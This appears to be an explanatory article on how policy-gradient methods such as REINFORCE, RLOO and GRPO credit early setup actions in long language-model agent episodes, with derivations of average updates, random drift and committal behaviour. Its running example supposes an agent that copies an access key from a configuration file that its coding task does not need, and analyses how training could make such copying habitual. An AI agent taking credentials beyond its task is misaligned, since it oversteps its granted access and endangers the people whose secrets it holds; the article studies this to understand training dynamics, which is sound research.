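# How policy-gradient training credits early setup actions in long agent episodes

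## One reward for many steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers now use it to train language-model agents, which work through a task over many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. The usual algorithms are policy-gradient methods, which estimate the gradient of the expected score (the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest) and take a step in that direction.

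In many agent tasks, the agent receives a single score at the end, and the training algorithm needs a rule for dividing it among the earlier steps. Marvin Minsky described this credit assignment problem in 1961. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (Schubert, 2022) defines it as determining what actions contributed to outcomes. The problem is hardest for actions near the start, whose benefit, if any, shows only much later. Some of these early actions acquire a tool, a file, or access to another system. An agent may learn to acquire such things because they help it finish tasks, or because they happened to be there when tasks went well, and its behavior can look the same in both cases.

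### The agent episode

An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) models it as a series of turns. At each turn, the agent reads a context (the task and the interaction so far) and produces a response that ends in a tool call, which is text that surrounding software executes. The tool's output comes back as an observation, and the next turn begins. After the last turn, the environment assigns one reward to the whole trajectory.

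In the training system of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, an episode ends when the model replies without calling a tool, uses up its budget of calls, reaches a length limit or hits a runtime error. A rule-based checker or a second language model scores the result only after the episode ends. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained a small agent on terminal tasks this way. The agent ran shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and hidden tests on the computer's final state set the reward. Such an outcome reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure, does not depend on the steps the agent took. Two episodes that both pass the tests score the same, even if the agent in one of them also looked through files unrelated to the task.

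The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the full history so far. What counts as one action depends on the purpose. Wei and colleagues treat each token, a word or fragment of a word, as an action because the model generates text one token at a time. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, treats the complete response at a turn as the action for agents. Questions about behaviour concern whole commands, although the training update works on individual tokens.

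*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same update rule for agents as for single replies, but applies it only to tokens that the policy generated. A package manager's output therefore enters the history and affects what comes next, but training does not make that output more or less likely. The history also doesn't capture the machine's whole state. Zhang points out that an agent sees the contents of a file system only through the commands it uses to inspect them.

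### The REINFORCE update

The basic policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After an episode it changes the parameters θ as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

R is the final reward, b is a baseline and α is a small step size. π(a_t | h_t) is the probability the policy gave to token a_t after the history h_t, and the sum runs over the T tokens the policy generated. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make a_t more likely after h_t. The update moves in that direction if the reward exceeds the baseline, making the episode's tokens more likely, and in the opposite direction if the reward falls short.

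The baseline is the reward expected beforehand. Without it, a reward of 0 or 1 would make every action in a successful episode more likely, and failed episodes would have no effect. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces noise in the updates and leaves their average unchanged, provided the baseline does not depend on the action being credited. Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) use the rewards of several attempts at the same task. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses a critic, a learned model that predicts the final reward from a point within the episode.

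In the simplest case, b is one number for the whole episode, so every term of the sum is multiplied by the same R − b. As Schubert explains, each action before an outcome therefore gets equal credit for it, even if the action was unnecessary or made the outcome less likely. With unlimited data, training still learns to favor the better actions, because higher rewards follow them on average. Schubert considers this sufficient for theoretical proofs but potentially inefficient in practice.

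In practice, training averages each parameter update over a batch of episodes. Wei and colleagues used between 128 and 2,048 episodes per batch for their terminal agents. A larger batch reduces the noise in the estimate but cannot remove bias, which is error in the same direction in every batch.

R − b stands in for the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action does on average than the policy usually does from the same point. Let V(h) be the average final reward when the policy continues from the history h, and let Q(h, a) be the average when it first takes the action a and then continues as usual. The advantage of a is Q(h, a) − V(h). It can be negative in an episode that succeeded and positive in one that failed.

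### A package and a credential

Suppose an agent has a coding task. Early in the episode, it may install a package that the task needs. It may also copy a credential the task doesn't need, such as an access key from a configuration file. Installing the package raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, and copying the credential has no effect on it. The policy takes each action with probability 0.5, independently of the other, so the average chance of success is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

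Installing the package and making the copy are both setup actions, meaning early actions whose benefit, if any, comes only later. Both are also acquisitive, because each gains the agent something it did not have. But the copy is incidental, because it does not change the chance of success, whatever other actions it accompanies. Installing has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, declining to install has an advantage of −0.3, and copying has an advantage of zero. A perfect critic would predict a 0.5 chance of success at the start and 0.8 once the package was installed, and the copy would not change its prediction.

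Suppose the agent does both in one episode and succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, R − b is 0.5. For simplicity, assume that a single adjustable number (a logit) controls each yes-or-no choice. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient of the chosen option's log-probability with respect to its logit is also 0.5. The update therefore raises the logits for the package and the credential by 0.25α each. One in five episodes with both actions fails, and the update then lowers both logits by 0.25α.

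So a single episode gives no basis for telling the two actions apart, but many episodes together do. The installation appears in 80 per cent of successful episodes and 20 per cent of failed ones, while the copy appears in half of each.

### Causing success and accompanying it

This toy example is designed so that the credential has no effect. In other cases, an early action can affect later success in quite different ways, and a success rate may not be enough to tell which.

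Installing the package leaves files on the disk that any agent taking over from that point will find. Schubert gives the standard test for such a causal effect: one variable affects another if intervening to set the first to different values changes the distribution of the second. The success rate is 0.8 in episodes where the installation is forced and 0.2 in episodes where it is blocked.

Other actions change only what the policy does later. The policy reads its whole history, including its own earlier commands. Suppose that the copied credential still does nothing on the machine, but that the policy later installs the package with probability 0.7 if the copy command is in its context, and 0.3 if it isn't. The probability of success is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 after copying, and 0.38 without it. Copying now has a real advantage of 0.12 under this policy. The advantage would disappear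 if the later steps were held fixed, or if the policy came to install the package every time. A plan that an agent writes for itself can work in the same way, and few people would call credit for a good plan misplaced.

Finally, an action may be correlated with success without causing it. Suppose the agent begins half of its episodes by listing the project directory. After a listing, it installs the package with probability 0.8 and independently copies the credential with probability 0.8. Without a listing, both probabilities are 0.2. Episodes with the copy now succeed about 61 per cent of the time and episodes without it about 39 per cent, almost the same gap as before, even though copying has no effect. Among the episodes that began with a listing, 68 per cent succeed whether or not the agent copied the credential. Differences between tasks can produce the same pattern if projects with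 stray credentials happen to be easier, and so can luck in a small batch.

Zhang defines credit in a way that distinguishes these cases. The exact state before the action is restored, and one branch runs with the action while another runs with a reference action. The same later policy finishes both, and the credit is the average difference in reward. The result depends on the choice of reference action and later policy. Installing the package has a credit of 0.6 relative to leaving it out, but 0.3 relative to the policy's usual mixture of installing and not installing, which is the advantage. The credential that prompts an installation has a credit of 0.12 relative to the usual mixture if the current policy finishes the episode, and zero if a fixed script does.

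Zhang shows that without such restored branches, it can be impossible to tell even whether an action raises or lowers the expected reward. In his construction, a hidden variable fixes the action, while the recorded text and the reward are the same in every episode. Two worlds can then produce identical records even though the action raises the expected reward by one half in one world and lowers it by one half in the other. The result is correct, but it requires an action that depends on something outside the text. A policy in training normally draws its actions at random, with probabilities determined by the text, so comparing different actions after the same history resembles a randomised trial. In practice, however, long episodes hardly ever pass through the same history twice, so an algorithm has to pool different histories, rely on a critic's predictions, or attach the final reward to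 everything that happened. This leaves open whether training strengthens an early acquisitive action because it caused success or only because it occurred in successful episodes.

### How long episodes are

Zhang gives a rough range of 200 to 800 tokens for single-turn answers to school-level mathematics problems. For agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the rough range is 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports SWE-bench episode lengths within that range of turns, with medians of 39 to 42 for Nemotron-3 30B and 70 to 74 for the much larger Nemotron-3 550B, depending on how the software managed the context.

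Harder tasks run much longer. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours to speed up a scientific program. On the first version of the benchmark, the nine models with published usage figures averaged between 254 and 967 steps and between 21 and 93 million tokens per task. The token counts include input that the model rereads at each step, so they work out to roughly 80,000 to 100,000 tokens per step, far more than an agent writes in one. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where a simulated user keeps sending requests, one of the longest sessions took more than 1,000 steps.

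Those are evaluations, which do not update the model. Wei and colleagues trained on shorter episodes, which averaged 26 to 30 turns and were capped at 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Even so, more than twenty turns typically followed a command at turn 3 before the only reward arrived.

It is less certain how much noise this length adds to the gradient estimate. Wei and colleagues prove that, with a reward between 0 and 1 and a limit on the size of each token's gradient, the variance of the REINFORCE estimate grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. The actual variance can be well below this bound. Zhang at one point estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn episode than in a single reply, but elsewhere rejects any universal multiplier based on length alone. The more cautious statement is better because the variance also depends on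 the baseline and on how the gradients of different actions correlate.

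## What trajectory-wide estimators credit on average

A trajectory-wide estimator gives every token of an episode the same advantage, so a single episode is not enough to separate the package's effect from the credential's. Averaged over the policy's random choices, however, the update to each action's probability depends only on that action's own effect on the reward. This follows from standard policy-gradient theory and holds even if no two episodes pass through the same history.

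### One choice, with the history held fixed

An agent's choice of action a after a history h contributes the term (R − b)∇log π(a | h) to the REINFORCE update. The average push at h is the average of this term over everything that could happen from h onwards.

1. Fix the action a and average over the rest of the episode, including later actions, tool outputs and luck. The reward R averages to Q(h, a), and b stays as it is.
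2. Average over the possible actions, weighting each by the probability π(a | h) that the policy takes it. This gives the sum over actions of π(a | h)∇log π(a | h)(Q(h, a) − b).
3. Replace π∇log π with ∇π, which is the same thing. The baseline's part of the sum is then b times the gradient of the total probability of all actions. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the baseline drops out.

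Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the last step for language models, with the prompt and all earlier tokens as the history. Since any number fixed before the choice drops out in the same way, V(h) can take the place of b:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big|\,h\big]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\,\big(Q(h,a)-V(h)\big)$$

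The last bracket is the true advantage of the action. The algorithm multiplies every token's gradient term by the same R − b without computing this advantage, but the average gradient is the same as if it had used the true advantage at each step.

This is because each action the policy samples works like a small randomised trial. Given the history, a random number determines the action, and that number is independent of the task's difficulty, the machine's hidden state and the luck of later steps. These other causes of success are therefore equally common, on average, in continuations with the action and continuations without it, so they add noise to R but do not bias the comparison.

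Each episode gives one very noisy estimate of the expected policy update at each history it passes through, and the errors average out when training adds up many such estimates. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to find two episodes with the same history and compare them.

### A two-way choice

For a yes-or-no choice, the average push takes a simple form. Let p be the probability of yes and let a single logit control it. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − p when the policy chooses yes and −p when it chooses no. The average push on the logit is therefore

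$$p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{yes}}-b)-(1-p)\,p\,(Q_{\text{no}}-b)=p(1-p)\,(Q_{\text{yes}}-Q_{\text{no}})$$

The average push on an action's logit is p(1 − p) times the action's effect on the chance of success. In the running example, installing the package raises that chance by 0.6, so the average push on its logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. Copying the credential has no effect, so its average push is 0. Counting the four possible outcomes with a baseline of 0.5 gives the same answer.

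| Outcome of the episode | Push on the logit | Frequency for the package | Frequency for the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action, succeeds | +0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Takes the action, fails | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Declines the action, succeeds | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Declines the action, fails | +0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average push | | +0.15 | 0 |

In the third row, the episode succeeds without the copy, so training on it makes declining more likely and lowers the logit for copying. Such episodes are as common as those that succeed with the copy, so their effects cancel on average. They also cancel with a baseline of zero. Failed episodes then have no effect, each success moves a logit by 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the averages are still 0.15 and 0.

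The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half and shrinks as p approaches zero, so even a very useful early action gains credit slowly if the policy rarely tries it. If the policy installed the package in only 1 per cent of episodes, the average push on the logit would be about 0.006, roughly 25 times smaller than before, although the package would be just as useful.

With more than two options, the average push on an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. An action's probability can then change even when the push on its logit is zero, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the next command is harmful with probability 0.6 and advantage −0.1, helpful with probability 0.1 and advantage +0.6, and incidental with probability 0.3 and advantage 0. On average, the harmful command's logit changes by −0.06α, the helpful command's by +0.06α, and the incidental command's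 not at all. To first order, the harmful command then loses 0.018α of probability, and the other two gain 0.009α each. The incidental command gains only because the harmful one has become less likely, and an exact gradient would produce the same change.

### Actions that good episodes take more often

In the earlier example, a directory listing makes the agent more likely both to install the package and to copy the credential. Episodes in which it copies the credential therefore succeed more often, even though copying has no effect on success. It might seem that training must reward copying because of this correlation.

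After a listing, the agent copies with probability 0.8 and succeeds 68 per cent of the time whether or not it copies, so R − b averages +0.18. Copies happen four times as often as refusals, but because the policy already gives them a high probability, each copy has a log-probability gradient of only 0.2, while each refusal has one of −0.8. Copies contribute 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.18 = +0.0288 to the average update and refusals contribute 0.2 × (−0.8) × 0.18 = −0.0288, so the two cancel. Without a listing, R − b averages −0.18, and the contributions cancel again with their signs reversed.

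The average push is therefore zero after each history, so it is also zero over any mixture of histories. Good and bad episodes differ in how often the agent reaches the listing, and the choice of whether to list the directory gets the credit for that. This choice has a real effect under the policy, since a listing makes the agent more likely to install the package.

### RLOO and GRPO

Suppose the policy makes G attempts at the same task, with rewards R₁ to R_G and mean reward R̄. RLOO compares each reward with the mean of the others:

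$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=R_i-\frac{G\bar R-R_i}{G-1}=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-\bar R)$$

The RLOO advantage is therefore the reward minus the group mean, multiplied by a constant slightly above 1. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language models trained on human preferences and treated the whole response as a single action. This produces the same update as giving every token the same advantage, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) extends the derivation to agents that take many steps, where one advantage again multiplies the log-probability of every action in the episode.

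*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that leaving an attempt's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that attempt's actions, so the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased. Including that reward does little harm. Wei and colleagues show that with the plain group mean as the baseline, the average estimate is 1 − 1/G times the true gradient, where G is the number of attempts per task. With the 16 attempts they used, the average update points in the right direction and is 15/16 of its proper size.

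GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. It also divides by the standard deviation σ_R of the group's rewards:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, RLOO gives each success an advantage of about +0.86 and each failure about −0.29, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero under both methods. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards Dr. GRPO.

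An incidental action still gets no push on average when the advantage is divided by σ_R. If the reward is 0 or 1 and the action leaves the chance of success unchanged, the group's rewards are independent of whether the agent took the action. So is anything computed from them, including R̄, σ_R and the advantage. Since the log-probability gradient averages to zero over the choice, its product with the advantage does too. The same reasoning covers other weights that depend only on the rewards, such as those that discard groups in which every attempt failed.

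For an action that matters, the average push is still proportional to p(1 − p) times the effect, but the division multiplies it by a factor that varies by task. In large groups this factor is 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the success rate on the task. It is 2 for a task the policy solves half the time and 3.3 for one it solves a tenth of the time. In groups of eight, the factors are about 1.9 and 2.3. They are closer together because many groups on the harder task contain no success. The factor is the same for every action within a task, so it does not change the comparison between the package and the credential.

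*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) measured this reweighting in a simulation of 6,000 tasks, each a single yes-or-no choice that determined success. The effect of choosing correctly was therefore 1, and the average push without the division was p(1 − p), the variance of the reward, where p is the success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation leaves the standard deviation, which falls more gradually as p approaches 0 or 1. The division modestly increased the share of the total gradient from tasks with success rates below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, from 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO to 17.0 per cent under GRPO.

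With graded rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which action GRPO favours. In a group of two, GRPO gives +1 to the higher reward and −1 to the lower. Suppose one action always earns 1, while another earns 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Both average 1, but the reliable action usually earns the higher reward, so GRPO pushes the policy towards it. Subtracting the mean without dividing would favour neither action on average.

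### Effects that depend on the current policy

In these formulas, an action's effect is its effect when the current policy finishes the episode, so it includes whatever the action leads the policy to do later. In the variant where seeing its own copy command makes the agent more likely to install the package, copying raises the chance of success by 0.24. When the probability of copying is 0.5, the average push on its logit is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. The push fades to zero as the agent learns to install the package every time, but by then the agent may copy credentials in most episodes, and nothing in the average update would make it stop.

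Credit for a setup action also depends on how well the agent uses what it has set up. Suppose a test server raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8, but only if the agent later runs its code there. If the agent does so one time in ten, gaining access to the server raises the chance of success by 0.06 on average. If it does so nine times in ten, the increase is 0.54, and the average update toward gaining access is nine times as large. The final reward therefore reinforces the early step mainly after the agent has learned the later ones.

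### When the result holds

The episodes must come from the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that practical systems often break this rule because they generate episodes and update the model at different speeds. Wei and colleagues allowed episodes from policies up to four versions old in their terminal runs.

Training on old episodes can shift the probability of an incidental action. Suppose an older policy copied the credential with probability 0.6 and the current one does so with probability 0.5. After the package is in place, the chance of success is 0.8 and the baseline is 0.5. If the update doesn't correct for the difference between the policies, the average gradient on the logit for copying is (0.8 − 0.5) × (0.6 − 0.5) = +0.03, even though copying has no effect on success. The update moves the current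 policy towards the older one when the chance of success is above the baseline, and away from it when the chance is below. Yao and colleagues use an example with three actions to show that REINFORCE can settle on an inferior action if the data come from a badly matched policy.

The standard correction multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old. A ratio for the whole episode would make the estimate exact, but it is a product over all the tokens and can become extremely large or almost zero. Most systems instead use a separate ratio for each token, which removes the spurious push on the credential if the system does not clip or discard the ratios. The estimate is still biased because the histories and the later behaviour come from the older policy.

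The update must also use the probability with which the policy sampled the action, given everything that influenced the choice. For a language model, that means the exact context it was given when it acted. If the software trims old tool outputs during the episode but training recomputes the probabilities from the untrimmed text, the cancellation fails. Zhang's construction, in which a hidden variable fixes the action, violates the same condition.

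Weighting an episode by its length can also invalidate the result, because an action can change the length without changing the chance of success. The original GRPO weights episodes this way by dividing each episode's contribution by its number of tokens.

Finally, the result holds only on average, and in any finite batch every action still receives some random credit. It also describes the gradient rather than the final change in the parameters. Wei and colleagues note that AdamW, the optimiser they and many others use, weakens the link between the two because it rescales the gradient before applying it.

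### The claim that uniform credit rewards useless steps

Papers on agent training often say that outcome rewards reinforce bad steps. On this account, a flawed step in a successful episode receives a positive advantage, so training makes it more common. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, describe this as the prevailing explanation of why agents trained with GRPO repeat themselves and make unproductive moves. Several groups have responded by adding rewards for individual steps.

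A single update reinforces every token of a successful episode, and much of this reinforcement probably goes to steps that made no difference. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) restarted a model from intermediate points in its solutions to mathematics problems and found that most steps barely changed its chance of answering correctly. They studied single written answers, and long agent episodes may contain a different share of such steps.

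The claim is wrong that these single updates reflect a systematic tendency, because the same flawed step also occurs in failed episodes, and other episodes succeed without it. Liu, Wu and colleagues calculate that if a policy takes an action with probability q, and the action raises the risk of failure by r, the action's expected contribution is qr(q − 1). This is the p(1 − p) formula with an effect of −r. On average, a harmful step therefore gets a negative push, and a step that makes no difference gets none. Many steps that look merely useless are slightly harmful, because they use up turns or context that the agent needs later.

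They add that the expected advantage could be positive for a flawed action that appears more often in successful episodes. But a positive average advantage doesn't mean that training reinforces the action. In the directory-listing example, the advantage of copy commands averages about +0.11, so anyone who logged advantages by command type would conclude that training favours copying. The average effect on copying is still zero, because the log leaves out the refusals, whose larger gradients cancel those from the copy commands. Any test of whether training reinforces an action must also count the episodes in which the agent could have taken it and did not.

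If useless steps do become more common under a trajectory-wide estimator, the cause must therefore be noise, an unmet condition, or updates for other actions that also affect these steps. Liu, Wu and colleagues favour the last explanation, which they call gradient coupling.

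## Random drift in actions that earn nothing

The average update for an incidental action is zero, but in most batches the action correlates slightly with reward by chance. Each update therefore changes the action's probability a little, the next update starts from the new probability, and nothing in the reward reverses the change. Over many updates, the policy can end up almost always or almost never copying the credential.

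### One group of eight attempts

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at the coding task. Four succeed, and four include the copy. Since copying has no effect, all 70 ways of spreading four copies over eight attempts are equally likely. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If the probability of copying is 0.5 and the update averages over the group, the logit changes as follows.

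| Copiers that succeed | Arrangements out of 70 | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.50α |
| 1 | 16 | −0.25α |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +0.25α |
| 4 | 1 | +0.50α |

In 17 of the 70 arrangements, or 24 per cent, at least three of the four copiers succeed and the update makes copying more likely. In another 17, at most one succeeds and the update makes copying less likely. With a step size α of 0.5, an update with three successful copiers raises the probability of copying from 0.5 to about 0.53. RLOO's advantages here are ±0.57, so its updates are a little over half as large.

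When three of the four attempts with the copy succeed, one of the four without it also succeeds. An action that truly raised the success rate from 25 to 75 per cent would typically produce the same eight records, and therefore the same update.

### Many updates

In general, the number of copies varies as well. Let N be the number of episodes in an update. Given the rewards, each choice to copy is an independent draw with variance p(1 − p), and GRPO's squared advantages average 1 within a group of mixed results. The change in the logit therefore has mean zero and standard deviation

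$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With N = 8 and p = 0.5, the typical step size is about 0.18α. Since the steps have no average direction, the logit follows a random walk. If α is 0.5, its typical distance from the start after 100 updates is about 0.85, which corresponds to a copying probability of about 0.3 or 0.7. Half of all runs drift up and half drift down, so a single run might show a clear preference even though the average over many runs would show none.

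The steps shrink as p approaches 0 or 1, because a policy that nearly always makes the same choice gives training little contrast to work with. For small steps, the average number of updates before the logit first reaches +L or −L, starting from zero, is

$$\frac{2N}{\alpha^2}\left(L^2+2\cosh L-2\right)$$

With N = 8 and α = 0.5, a run takes about 160 updates on average to reach a probability of 0.25 or 0.75, 760 to reach 0.1 or 0.9, and 7,600 to reach 0.01 or 0.99. Steps at 0.99 are a fifth as large as steps at 0.5, so a run that drifts close to 0 or 1 stays there for a long time, with the policy copying almost never or almost always.

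An action that starts out rare also becomes more common on average, even though its average logit stays the same. If its probability is 0.1, raising the logit by 1 gives 0.23 and lowering it by 1 gives 0.04, for an average of 0.14.

These numbers assume that one logit controls copying in every episode, which is a strong simplification. If each history had its own logit, drift could not create a habit, because training hardly ever revisits a long history. In a language model, similar situations share parameters to an unknown degree. In the example, α stands for the learning rate times the squared length of the logit's gradient, and nobody has measured that product for a habit such as copying credentials. Updates for the episode's other tokens also move the shared parameters, which adds noise in longer episodes. The calculation shows how drift works and what it depends on, but we can't use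 it to predict how many updates a real model would need.

### Comparison with genetic drift

In population genetics, genetic drift is a change in how common a gene variant is, caused by chance differences in who reproduces. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO to this process, with selection corresponding to the average update and drift corresponding to the error from sampling a finite group.

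*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (Fabbricatore and Palyulin, 2022) works out the correspondence with population genetics for a choice between two actions. It studies the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how much the step changes the policy's probabilities. The updates contain a selection term proportional to the difference in reward, a random term with variance proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of the actions, and a smaller term that resembles mutation because it pushes the policy away from certainty. Motoo Kimura's equation for competing gene variants has the same three parts, with one over the population size in place of the squared learning rate multiplied by the spread of the rewards.

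The match is looser for the ordinary gradient. Rad and colleagues give the same p(1 − p) form for GRPO's noise in the logits, but converting that noise to probabilities multiplies its variance by a further (p(1 − p))². As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the variance of a step in probability falls 25-fold under the natural gradient and about 16,000-fold under the ordinary one.

This changes the long-run outcome. A gene variant that drifts to zero is lost unless mutation restores it, and a neutral variant's chance of eventually taking over equals its starting frequency. Under the ordinary gradient, the probability of copying never reaches 0 or 1, and the ideal random walk always returns eventually to the middle of the range. An action that began at 10 per cent would in time be as likely to be common as rare. But the return can take far longer than any training run, so in practice the policy keeps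 whatever preference it had when training stopped.

### Batch size, learning rate and baseline

Quadrupling the episodes per update, or halving the step size, makes drift take four times as many updates to cover the same distance. With 128 episodes, the smallest batch in the terminal-agent runs of Wei and colleagues, drifting to 0.1 or 0.9 would take about 12,000 updates at α = 0.5. Halving the step size also slows real learning, but if training runs for twice as many updates to compensate, the variance of the drift still falls by half.

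Larger batches also let training reliably detect smaller effects. Suppose copying lowers the chance of success by one percentage point, from about 50 per cent. With α = 0.5 and one group of eight per update, copying still reaches 90 per cent before it reaches 10 per cent in about 21 per cent of runs, compared with about 0.5 per cent of runs with four groups per update. Installing the package raises the chance of success by 60 points, so its average push is larger than the noise even in a single group of eight. Drift therefore matters mainly for actions that barely affect success.

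The size of the drift also depends on the baseline. If advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the variance of the push on an incidental action is proportional to the average of (R − b)². On a task that the policy solves 90 per cent of the time, this average is 0.09 with a baseline of 0.9 and 0.90 with no baseline, so the variance is ten times as large without the baseline.

With a group-mean baseline, drift also fades as the policy masters a task, because more groups contain only successes. Dividing by the standard deviation slows the fading. In groups of eight, when the success rate rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the variance falls to 19 per cent of its earlier value without the division and to 34 per cent with it.

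### Commitment to arbitrary actions

A baseline can affect what the policy learns even when it doesn't change the gradient variance. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance one, so that both gave the same gradient variance. With the low baseline, R − b is usually positive, so training reinforces whatever the policy did. The policy then does it more often, and training reinforces it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With the high baseline, training tends to discourage whatever the policy just did, so the policy keeps trying alternatives for longer.

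Their simplest example has two actions, one that always earns 1 and one that always earns 0. They trained with the natural policy gradient and a baseline of −1, so even the worthless action had a positive R − b. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the policy settled on the worthless action 5, 14 or 22 per cent of the time, rising with the step size. They also proved that, with positive probability, the policy chooses the worthless action forever. The small-step equations of Fabbricatore and Palyulin do not rule this out, because natural-gradient steps can become very large when the policy is nearly certain of an action.

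The ordinary gradient is safer than the natural gradient when the policy keeps choosing the same action and training keeps rewarding it. Ordinary gradient steps shrink as the alternative's probability shrinks, so that probability falls only as one over the number of updates, which is slow enough for the policy to sample the alternative again eventually. Under the natural gradient, the probability falls exponentially, and the policy may never return to the alternative.

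Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general measure, the committal rate, which is how fast a policy becomes certain of an action if it samples nothing else. They proved that the ordinary gradient finds the best action in the long run, while the natural gradient and a version that divides the gradient by its length each have a positive probability of committing to any action. They also found that algorithms that see only their own samples must sometimes fail if they converge faster than one over the number of updates.

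Neither paper settles what happens to the credential. Mei and colleagues assume that one action is uniquely best and that rewards are noiseless, so their guarantee doesn't cover two actions that earn the same reward. Their distinction also doesn't fit current practice neatly. AdamW enlarges small gradients, as the riskier methods do, but it rescales parameters that many actions share, so its effect on any one rare choice is hard to predict.

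Reward noise can also help a policy move away from a poor action. In the experiments in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), policies that almost always chose a poor action at the start learned to move away from it under a modified gradient estimator when the rewards were noisy. Without reward noise, this didn't happen under any of the methods tested.

### Preferences among equally good answers

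The same issue arises with style when several correct answers earn the same reward. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed a simple classifier that answers with one token and has several equivalent tokens for each correct answer. They proved that if the model starts with no preference among equivalent tokens, training with exact gradients never creates one. An exact gradient here sums over every possible answer, weighted by its probability, so equivalent tokens always receive the same update.

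Sampling breaks this symmetry. Suppose a class has six equivalent tokens, as in the simulations, and the model samples one of them and earns a reward. In units of the step size, the sampled token's preference rises by 5/6 and the other five each fall by 1/6. The average change over possible samples is zero, but every rewarded sample creates some preference. Averaging over K sampled answers divides the variance of the change by K but doesn't remove it.

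Liang and colleagues add that once a preference exists, the average of later updates need not be zero. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad and colleagues model how such a preference can grow, treating each recurring way of solving a problem as an action with its own logit. In their model, the equally correct solution that starts with the highest probability eventually displaces the others, even with exact gradients, because the average gradient for a logit is the action's probability times its advantage.

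An incidental action gets no average push when the policy chooses it separately, with its own logits, but it can get one when a single choice covers both it and a useful action. Suppose the policy picks among three whole plans: install the package and copy the credential (probability 0.3), only install the package (0.1), or do neither (0.6). Installing succeeds 80 per cent of the time and doing neither 20 per cent, so both installing plans have an advantage of 0.36. The average push is 0.108α for the plan with the copy and 0.036α for the plan without it. The share of installations that include the copy therefore grows from its initial 75 per cent, although the copy contributes nothing.

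Chance can thus make one of several equivalent plans more likely than the others, and the average update then widens the gap. A language model generates a plan token by token but shares parameters across the tokens, so its behaviour probably lies between the two cases.

### When drift acquires a direction

Training on episodes from an older policy can give the random walk a direction. So can truncated sampling, a common practice in which the software discards the least likely tokens at each step and samples from the rest.

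Suppose the policy copies the credential with probability 0.5, and the software discards rare commands with a total probability of 0.05 before sampling. Copying then makes up 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 of the samples. If episodes from this point have an average advantage of +0.3 whichever command the agent runs, the average push on the logit for copying is 0.3 × (0.526 − 0.5) = +0.008. A discarded command with probability 0.05 gets a push of −0.015 because it is never sampled. With an average advantage of −0.3, the signs reverse. Common incidental actions therefore become more likely at points where the average advantage is positive and less likely where it is negative.

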